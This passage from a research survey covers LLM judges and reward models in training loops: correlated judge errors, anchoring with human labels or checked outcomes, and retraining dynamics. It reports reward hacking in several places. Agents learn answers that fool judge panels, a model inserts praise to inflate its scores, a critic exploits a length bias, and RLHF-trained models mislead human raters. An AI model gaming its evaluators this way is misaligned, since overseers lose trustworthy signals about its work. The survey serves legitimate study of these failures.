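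Correlation explains only part of that 55 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have unanimously accepted 47 per cent, since even the strictest judge accepted 57 per cent on its own. Training had produced answers that each judge tended to accept. After training, all three judges accepted a wrong answer in 255 cases where they had not all accepted the agent's earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

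Rewarding the agent for convincing the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 per cent, with no change in accuracy. A larger Qwen judge that had played no part in training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56 to 85 per cent.

A short argument shows why changing the voting rule doesn't solve this. Let $s$ be an answer's plausibility, and let judge $i$ accept it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. Given $s$, the judges decide independently. A voting rule is monotone if one more vote to accept never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone. Any monotone rule that accepts when every judge does must satisfy

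$$P(\text{panel accepts} \mid s) \;\ge\; \prod_i q_i(s).$$

Suppose training makes wrong answers so plausible that each of three judges independently accepts them with probability 0.98. Requiring all three to accept an answer then lets through 94 per cent of the wrong ones, and any rule requiring fewer acceptances lets through at least as many. With twenty judges, the unanimous rule would let through only 67 per cent, but this rises to 98 per cent if the answers become plausible enough for each judge to accept them with probability 0.999. Adding judges makes the agent's task harder, but the task is still to produce answers that the judges accept.

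The same model explains why the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose each judge accepts half of the wrong answers with probability 0.9, because they are plausible, and the other half with probability 0.3. Each judge then accepts 60 per cent of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, all three judges would accept 22 per cent of wrong answers. In this example all three accept 38 per cent, because they tend to accept the same plausible ones.

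The argument fails if a judge responds to something other than plausibility. If one judge checks the arithmetic and accepts at most 5 per cent of wrong answers, however plausible, a panel that must be unanimous also accepts at most 5 per cent. A panel is therefore worth having if it includes such a judge, but we can't tell that from the number of judges.

### How often models make the same mistakes

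*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size where these were known.

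Shared errors can produce a judge–truth gap without any training. Suppose a judge marks an answer right whenever it matches its own. The judge answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly, and the agent answers 50 per cent correctly, all of them questions the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on the remaining 20 per cent, and if they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those, the gap is 0.12. With chance agreement, it would be 0.07. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture as the judge.

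Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models' answers match, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would match if the models were independent but equally accurate. For two models that are right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.65. If they match on 80 per cent of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42.

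Goel and colleagues found that each of nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, after controlling for accuracy. Among 130 models, similarity also rose with capability. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim to have established a cause. They also found that when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels, it improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar.

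For a panel, a standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both applied the formula to panels of language models. Hossain and colleagues tested the first two panels below on pairs of responses with a known better one, and Kohli tested the third on whether one sentence follows from another:

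| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |

The three frontier judges were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When Kohli's panel was unanimous, it was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if the judges had been independent. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the shortfall in accuracy, even when given the correct labels. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguity, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

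A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be accurate. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges reached 93.3 per cent accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges reached 91.5 per cent. Correlation reduces how much the judges' agreement adds to a single judge's verdict. Correlation measured on a general sample can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a subgroup of judges failed together, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the panel's majority became less reliable.

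In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

All these studies measured fixed models on answers that had not been optimized to score well with them. In a training loop, the agent is trained to produce answers that its judge accepts, so correlations on ordinary answers probably understate the problem.

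### A judge that answers first

The Qwen judge could solve most of the problems it was marking wrongly. Given only the question, it was right 93 per cent of the time. Yet when the prompt told it to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the trained agent's wrong answers. The researcher then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge could still see the agent's answer, but it accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers.

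This protection has a bound. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the agent's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Let $b$ be the judge's accuracy on the questions that the agent gets wrong. Then

$$f \le 1 - b.$$

With $b$ at 0.93, a judge working independently can accept at most 7 per cent of wrong answers. This judge accepted 71.9 per cent, so it hadn't been working independently, whatever its instructions were. If $b$ were 0.5 and the judge repeated the agent's mistake in 60 per cent of the remaining cases, as in Kim and colleagues' HELM results, it would accept 30 per cent of wrong answers.

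The researcher also hid the agent's answer from the judge completely and used the matches as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit, so the change prevented false progress. But accuracy again stayed roughly flat, so the agent didn't learn more mathematics.

Solving a problem before judging other solutions does not help weak judges. On 120 programming problems, the researcher had a judge choose the best of 16 programs and then ran hidden tests on its choice. Committing to its own solution first reduced the judge–truth gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

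The method also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out essays. For future work, the researcher suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric before reading an essay. This would stop the essay from influencing the rubric, but if the agent and judge share a mistaken idea of what makes an essay good, the rubric will contain that mistake too.

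## Anchoring the judge to a signal from outside the loop

When the agent and the judge share a mistake, correcting it takes information that neither of them produced. An anchor is information of this kind that developers use in training or in an audit.

### Five kinds of anchor

| Anchor | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen early judge | The judge can't drift along with the agent | The judge's original errors, and errors on new kinds of answer |
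| Written principles | The criteria stay the same from round to round | How the judge interprets them |
| Stored human labels | Errors on answers like the stored ones | Errors on answers unlike them |
| Fresh human labels | Errors on the answers the agent gives now | Answers the agent doesn't give, and the raters' own mistakes |
| Checked outcomes | Errors that a test or measurement exposes | Whatever the test doesn't measure |

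A frozen judge can still become less reliable as the answers it grades change, a problem that *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that a fixed reward model worsens reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

A good judge can still give reliable rewards for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge in advance, so that answers it scored at 0.8 would be right about 80 per cent of the time. The paper then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter agent on the judge's scores for 100 steps. Over 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the agent's true accuracy, so the agent had found no way to inflate it. But 100 steps is a short run, and calibration is easiest on questions with an answer key, like these.

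Written principles keep the criteria constant, but a model still has to apply them. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge grades using a rubric and a source document that the agent can't see. The agent's reward rose on both training and held-out questions. But the same judge graded both sets, and the paper leaves open whether the judge is reliable because it has no independent measure of the judge's agreement with people.

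Stored human labels can help detect changes in the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a fixed set of items that people label before monitoring starts. The current judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals. The items and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in these scores must come from the judge. But the scores on these items won't change if the agent starts writing a new kind of answer that the judge scores incorrectly.

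Only fresh labels and checked outcomes add information about the answers the agent gives now. Fresh labels take people's time in every round, and outcomes can be checked only for some tasks.

### How much weight an anchor needs

A short calculation shows how an anchor's weight affects where a loop settles. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular system.

Let $e_t$ be the judge's error after round $t$, for example the number of points by which it overrates long answers. Suppose developers refit the judge only on labels that the loop generates. Those labels carry over a share $\rho$ of the old error and add a new bias $b$, so the next error is $\rho e_t + b$. If correct human labels have weight $\lambda$ in the refit and the loop's own labels have the remaining $1-\lambda$, then

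$$e_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)(\rho e_t + b).$$

The fixed point is

$$e^* = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,b}{1-(1-\lambda)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the results are:

| Weight of human labels ($\lambda$) | Settled error | Share of any deviation left after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10b | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 9.1b | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 4.7b | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.91b | 0.45 |

All four loops are contractions, but the one without an anchor settles at an error 11 times as large as the one with an anchor weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.1 removes only a tenth of the bias that enters each round, but it more than halves the settled error because it also removes a tenth of the inherited error each round. To keep the settled error below $b$, the weight must be at least 0.47.

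If the loop passes on all of its old error ($\rho = 1$), the error grows by $b$ every round without an anchor. An anchor with weight 0.1 makes the error converge to $9b$. Convergence in such a loop is therefore evidence that an anchor is present, but the error at the limit can still be large.

The anchor also has to stay in place throughout training. If developers run the loop with a weight of 0.5 until it settles and then stop collecting labels, the error rises from $0.91b$ to $6.8b$ within ten rounds and approaches $10b$, and the early labels affect only how long this takes.

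The calculation treats all answers alike, although labels have no weight on answers that the agent never gives.

### What retraining converges to

The calculation also assumes that each label comes entirely from a human or entirely from the loop. A single label can mix the two, for example when a rater sees the judge's score and leans towards it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses this kind of feedback. Its example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time.

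Let $f_t(x)$ be the current model's score for item $x$. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for the item is

$$s(x) + \beta f_t(x).$$

The stable signal $s$ ($\alpha f^*$ in the paper) is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The feedback coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the score influences the outcome. For a judge, $x$ is an answer, $f_t(x)$ is its current score, and the outcome is the next label it receives.

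In each round, retraining chooses the scores that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$. If the average outcome for an item is $m$, the best score is $m/(1+\delta)$. The update rule is therefore

$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + \beta f_t(x)}{1+\delta}.$$

The retraining loop has a fixed point at $s(x)/(1+\delta-\beta)$, and each round multiplies the distance from that point by $k = \beta/(1+\delta)$. Retraining converges from any starting point if $k$ lies between −1 and 1.

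Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90 per cent on how the platform ranks an item and 10 per cent on its quality $q$, so $s = 0.1q$ and $\beta = 0.9$ in the formula. Without a penalty, the fixed point is $0.1q/(1 - 0.9) = q$, so the loop recovers the item's quality even though quality has little influence in any one round. It does so slowly, taking 22 rounds to remove nine-tenths of the initial error.

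If $\beta$ is 1 or more, retraining without a penalty doesn't settle. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, a score that starts at 0 goes to 1, 4, 13 and 40. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't cover feedback this strong. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty can still make retraining settle, and suggests twice $\beta$ as one safe choice. In this example that is a penalty of 6, which reduces $k$ to 3/7, and the score settles at 0.25.

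Developers normally add such a penalty to stop a model from overfitting its training sample. Here it reduces the influence of each round's scores on the next. It also shrinks the scores, which in this example settle at a quarter of the stable signal. Every item's score shrinks by the same factor, so the items are still ranked correctly. Hardt therefore says that retraining converges to the direction of the stable signal, not to the signal itself.

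Rescaling the scores to a fixed overall size after each round also works. The scores then converge to the stable signal's direction for any strength of positive feedback, unless they start exactly opposite to that direction.

The theorem lets the model change how often each item appears, as long as no item disappears. An agent that stops giving some answers violates this condition.

### A constant bias and uneven feedback

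The stable signal only has to be independent of the model, and a constant bias meets that requirement as well as human value does. Suppose the developers' grading instructions add 0.3 to the label of every long answer in every round. A short answer has a human value of 0.8 and a long one 0.6, so their stable signals are 0.8 and 0.9. With feedback of 0.5 and no penalty, their scores settle at 1.6 and 1.8. A penalty of 3 lowers the scores to 0.23 and 0.26. The long answer scores higher under any penalty for which the loop converges, because both signals are divided by the same number.

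Hardt's result therefore gives a reason to expect that the loop's own influence will disappear, while constant outside influences will remain, including any prejudice that raters bring to every round.

Uneven feedback can also put answers in the wrong order, even without any bias. Raters may lean on the judge's score more heavily when an answer is hard to check. Suppose answer A is easy to check and has feedback of 0.2, while answer B is hard to check and has feedback of 0.6:

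| | Human value | Feedback | Settled score, no penalty | Settled score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.24 |

Without a penalty, A settles at $1.0/0.8 = 1.25$ and B at $0.8/0.4 = 2$, so the judge scores the worse answer higher. If both scores start at 0, the first round sets them to 1.0 and 0.8, which is correct. The second round sets them to 1.20 and 1.28, and B stays ahead from then on. More retraining makes this judge worse, even though the loop is converging and human value is the only outside signal.

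Any penalty above 1.2 restores the right order. With a penalty of 3, the settled scores are $1.0/3.8$ and $0.8/3.4$. These differ by less than 0.03, so developers who use them as rewards would have to scale them up. As the penalty grows, differences in feedback matter less, and the ratio between the two scores approaches the true ratio of 1.25.

Hardt also shows how to recover the stable signal before the loop converges. Without a penalty, the feedback coefficient is the ratio of one round's change in score to the previous round's change. B's score rises by 0.8 in the first round and 0.48 in the second, so the coefficient is $0.48/0.8 = 0.6$. Subtracting 0.6 times B's old score from its new one leaves 0.8, its human value. The method fails if the feedback or the signal varies over time in an unknown way. It also can't separate human value from a constant bias, because both are part of $s$.

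### Real data in a diet of generated text

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that developers retrain on a mixture of real text and the previous model's output. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real text, $P_t$ the model's distribution after $t$ rounds, and $\lambda_t$ the share of real text in that round's mixture (Hardt uses $\lambda_t$ for the generated share). With unlimited data, the retrained model reproduces the mixture exactly, so

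$$P_{t+1} - P^* = (1-\lambda_t)(P_t - P^*).$$

If a tenth of the text is real in every round, about half of the initial difference remains after seven rounds. The share of real text can shrink from round to round and the difference will still fall to zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and half of the initial difference remains forever. With no real text, the model stays where it started.

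This is the earlier calculation with $\rho = 1$ and $b = 0$, because the generated text passes on the old error but adds none of its own. If a judge selects the generated text and slightly favours padded passages, each round adds new bias. With real shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error would then grow without limit, by about $b/2$ per round. A shrinking anchor can therefore remove an initial error, but it can't keep the error bounded when every round adds bias.

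Keeping all earlier data weakens the anchor, because old generated text never leaves the pool. If each round adds $r$ units of real text and $g$ units of generated text, Hardt shows that the difference falls roughly in proportion to $t^{-r/(r+g)}$. If a tenth of the new text is real, halving the difference takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the loop has already run.

### When people's preferences follow the model

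Human choices can also stop being independent of the loop. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users who choose among a model's outputs while their tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. In their setup, developers then retrain the model on the outputs users chose.

Suppose users start with no preference between two unrelated styles, and the model writes in style A 60 per cent of the time. In the first round, users choose between the candidates they see without regard to style, so A's share stays at 60 per cent. But seeing more of A shifts their taste towards it. They then choose A more often, the next model writes more of it, and eventually only A is left. A model that started with 60 per cent B would end with only B. In either case, users end up liking what the model writes, so asking them would not reveal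 a problem.

Wei and colleagues prove that training only on chosen outputs has a separate equilibrium of this kind for every possible output. Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference set makes the loop a contraction with a single equilibrium.

The paper's bound on how strongly the selection step responds to a change in the model guarantees a contraction only if reference data make up more than five-sixths of each training set, however weak the users' preferences are. The required share rises to over 99 per cent at a moderate setting, where users shown two outputs with opposite features choose the one they like 88 per cent of the time. These conditions are sufficient but may be far from necessary.

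The single equilibrium depends on the reference set, and Wei and colleagues propose choosing that set deliberately to steer the outcome, for example to preserve variety. But a skewed selection of text would steer the loop just as reliably.

Related work also finds that outside data help, though not in every respect. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that retraining without regularisation is unstable under bounded errors in the reward, while retraining with regularisation is stable in two regimes. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on one another's outputs. It finds that real data help to stabilise them, and that human selection raises reward for a single model. But a model that trains on outputs selected by another model's users also absorbs those users' preferences,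 which may differ from those of its own users.

### Fresh labels over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated labelling in an actual training loop, running four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for research on human feedback. The agent had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human labellers compared pairs of the agent's answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran most settings eight times with different random seeds.

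The researchers compared three ways to train each new judge: on the labels from all rounds so far, on the newest labels alone, or on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's labels. Pooling all the labels worked best, particularly when training moved the agent a moderate distance from its starting policy. The fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably comes from having more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled set is four times as large as one round's.

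This doesn't conflict with Hardt's result on growing pools, because his pools retain text that earlier models generated, while every label in Wolf and colleagues' pool came from the outside standard.

Fresh labels mattered most for agents that had moved far from their starting policy. After the first round, the 7-billion-parameter model gave such agents negative scores. After later rounds, their scores stayed positive at the same distance. However, the gains faded, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth round under every design. The judge's scores still diverged from the outside standard when the agent moved far enough. Larger judges did consistently better, so some of the remaining error probably comes from limits on what a small judge can represent.

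Combining the judges from successive rounds worked less well than pooling their labels. With the smaller judges, averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the latest judge alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

Correcting the judge didn't necessarily fix the agent. The agent improved steadily when the researchers restarted it from the same checkpoint in every round. But when they continued from the previous round's agent, it over-optimised early and couldn't recover, and its average score by the outside standard stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its answers had become much less varied, so the corrected judge had few real differences to compare. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the newly trained agent helped on average, but the worst runs still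 didn't recover.

### A loop small enough to measure exactly

The blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) compares several remedies in a single toy loop. The agent writes sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which allows only 4,096 answers. Each answer has a fixed true quality, so Sarr could calculate the agent's expected quality exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The agent and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts out partly aligned with true quality. The results below are averages over five runs, and "alignment" means the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

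| Training loop | Agent's true quality | Judge's alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updated with the agent | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Several judges averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge reset periodically | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated a tenth as often | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates plus a small labelled correction | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| 10 per cent anchor to true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

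In the loop without an anchor, true quality rose once and then stalled, while the judge's scores for the agent kept rising. By the third iteration, the agent was giving almost the same answer every time.

Freezing the judge kept its alignment much higher but barely improved the agent. The loop with slower updates produced a much better agent, although its judge was slightly less aligned than the frozen one. The judge's alignment across all 4,096 answers is therefore a poor guide to how good the agent becomes. An agent concentrates on the few answers that score highest, and a judge can rank most answers well while making its worst mistakes on those few.

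Updating the judge less often gave about half the improvement of the true anchor, without any outside information. Sarr attributes this to the agent having more time to explore before the judge drifted. The small correction used true-quality labels on 5 per cent of the answers and helped mainly when the judge was also changing slowly.

Sarr calls the 10 per cent anchor an upper bound rather than a practical result, since it continuously corrects the judge using the true quality function. Some of the other differences are also less certain than they appear, because one unanchored run did much worse than the others and lowered the unanchored average, and because Sarr reports the best of several settings for each remedy. Averaging several judges removed the bad run but didn't raise the best quality the loop could reach.

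### Checked outcomes

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) test the effect of the labels' source more directly in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model and separately measured the reward its answers earned when executed. With the reward model frozen, its scores rose while the executed reward fell by 90 per cent. When they refitted the reward model on checked outcomes for 10 per cent of the answers, the executed reward ended six times as high as in the frozen run. If both figures use the same baseline, the executed reward still fell by about 40 per cent with refitting.

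A control run refitted the reward model on the same number of labels from a language-model judge, and it did worse than refitting on checked outcomes. The benefit therefore depended on the source of the labels, not just on updating the reward model.

In their smaller experiments with short programs, checking programs that the current search favoured was about ten times as efficient as checking random ones. This suggests using a limited number of checks on the programs the search favours. The finding fits with Sarr's results, since the judge's errors matter most on the answers that training selects.

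An anchor can also correct the wrong property of the judge. Suppose checks show that a judge's scores are 0.2 too high on average, so developers subtract 0.2 from every score. The scores are now right on average, but the judge still ranks the same answer first. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that corrections of this kind can't improve selection, and found that they could make the most deceptive errors worse. To improve selection, the refitted judge has to be able to recognise the feature that makes a bad answer look good.

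The experiments are presented as tests of a mechanism, not as evidence about frontier models. A planned alarm, meant to warn developers when the reward model had drifted, failed its first test.

Developers can also put the check into the agent's reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains a model to predict what a computer environment will return after an action, such as the output of a terminal command. A language-model judge scores each prediction on five criteria, for a total between 5 and 25. For part of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives it 0 or 25. The reward combines the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of nine to one, and the report calls the program's check an "objective anchor".

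The judge needed an outside signal because the model had learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as saying that an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated". This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team responded with the rule-based check, stricter instructions for the judge, and a filter that passed only the prediction itself to the judge. Because the team used all three, the report can't show how much the check contributed.

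If the ratio is a weighted average, the check can offset only modest errors by the judge. A correct prediction gains 2.5 points from the check, but a wrong one still earns more if the judge overrates it by more than 2.8 points relative to the correct one, which is just over half a mark on each criterion. The check also doesn't change the judge, so the judge will make the same mistake next time.

Wang and colleagues give the checked outcome more weight, and their results show that it also matters when the agent's self-assessments are added to its reward. They compared schedules for doing this on WebShop, a simulated shopping task. The simulator's check of whether the agent had succeeded counted in full throughout.

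| Use of self-assessments as reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full weight from the start | 39.7 |
| Never | 49.2 |
| Added after a delay and kept | 53.2 |
| Added after a delay and later withdrawn | 56.3 |

Adding the internal reward at once was worse than leaving it out, even with a correct outside signal in every episode.

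## When the human signal is itself incomplete or mistaken

An anchor moves the loop's limit towards whatever its labels express, including their mistakes. The calculation of an anchor's weight assumed that human labels were correct. Suppose instead that raters overrate long answers by $d$ points in every round. The judge's error then settles at

$$e^* = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,b + \lambda d}{1-(1-\lambda)\rho}.$$

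As the weight $\lambda$ rises to 1, the loop's own bias $b$ drops out and the settled error becomes $d$. More labels of the same kind don't reduce $d$.

Labels can fail to capture what humans want. Raters may approve wrong answers, or their choices may fit more than one set of values. The judge may be unable to represent what raters want, and the training loop may change the raters themselves.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

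*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on a stand-in for human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python.

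For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing a problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

People then checked answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes with the full passage, while programming students had ten minutes and could run the code.

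| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. In the second, raters ended up less accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues kept their reward fixed during training, but in an adaptive loop developers would next collect labels on the trained agent's answers, which these raters judged least reliably.

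The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests but every test the rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and raters' approval of wrong answers increased much less.

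*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the passage. As a result, the agent could rarely work out the right answer, and the judge could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded.

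They repeated the general-preference setting with Llama 3.1, gave the agent and the judge the full passage, and had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the agent's passages and hid them from the judge, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the lost learning.

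Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retest the other two settings, though they found that the code had also cut short about 30 per cent of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was intentional, because hurried raters can't check long texts either.

The re-examination undercuts the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but not the finding that human raters with the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training a model against a judge that lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones can produce arguments that also fool people.

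### Giving the judge a critic

Developers can help a judge by having a critic look for errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic. The solver answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen judge reads both texts and votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder.

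Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, whereas adding one kept the judge's verdicts in line with the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

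The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also restricted useful explanations. The judge was a language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about human raters. Since the solver and critic share one network, the critic is also unlikely to point out a systematic error that the network makes in both roles.

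### Comparisons that fit two sets of values

Even raters who never make a mistake can give the judge too little information to determine what humans want. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable if other reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much developers collect.

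Suppose a coding assistant can bring about three outcomes, and two reward functions value them as follows:

| Outcome | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 3 | 3 |
| Reports the bug without fixing it | 1 | 2 |
| Breaks the program | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank the outcomes in the same order, so perfect raters make the same choices under either. The functions also agree on what the assistant should do about easy bugs that it can always fix. They disagree about a hard bug, where an attempted repair works half the time and otherwise breaks the program. The attempt is worth 1.5 on average under both functions. Under the first, the assistant should try the repair because reporting is worth only 1, but under the second, it should report the bug.

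Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough when chance is involved. Raters who make mistakes can reveal more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters with the first set of values would prefer a fix to a report 88 per cent of the time and a report to a breakage 73 per cent of the time. With the second set, these percentages would swap.

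This works only if raters' mistakes follow the model. If raters instead choose the wrong option at random in one comparison in ten, every pair splits 90 to 10 under either set of values. A Bradley–Terry judge fitted to equal numbers of each pair would then place reporting exactly halfway between the other two outcomes, which is wrong under both sets of values.

Another ambiguity remains even if the mistakes do follow the model. Suppose raters compare medical advice by its average result. A treatment leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y the other half, and rest is worth 0.5. One reward function values X and Y at 1 each, while another values X at 4 and Y at −2. The treatment averages 1 under both, so raters would prefer it to rest at the same rate under either function. If circumstances later change so that the treatment always leads to Y, it is still better than rest under the first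 function but worse under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for data that depend on rewards only through the expected value of each action, as some expert demonstrations do. If an action's consequences change, a reward function that fits the data can assign the action any expected reward in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads.

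Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If every compatible reward function recommends the same action, developers don't need to know which is right, and Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data suffice for choosing the best policy if the environment doesn't change. When the ambiguity does matter, developers can ask raters more informative questions. For example, asking a rater to choose between reporting the bug and an even chance of fixing or breaking the program would distinguish the two functions in the table. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity in the medical example.

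Labels may also leave out a criterion. If raters check only the final answer to a problem, a sound derivation and an invented one earn the same reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the best achievable reward changes smoothly as the reward function changes, but the best policy can jump when several actions are tied. Here, a reward error of 0.001 in favour of the invented derivation is enough to make it the optimal choice. The score barely changes, but anyone who relies on the derivation may lose a great deal. A small reward for sound reasoning would break the tie the other way, but developers can add one only if they know which criterion is missing.

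### A judge that cannot represent what raters want

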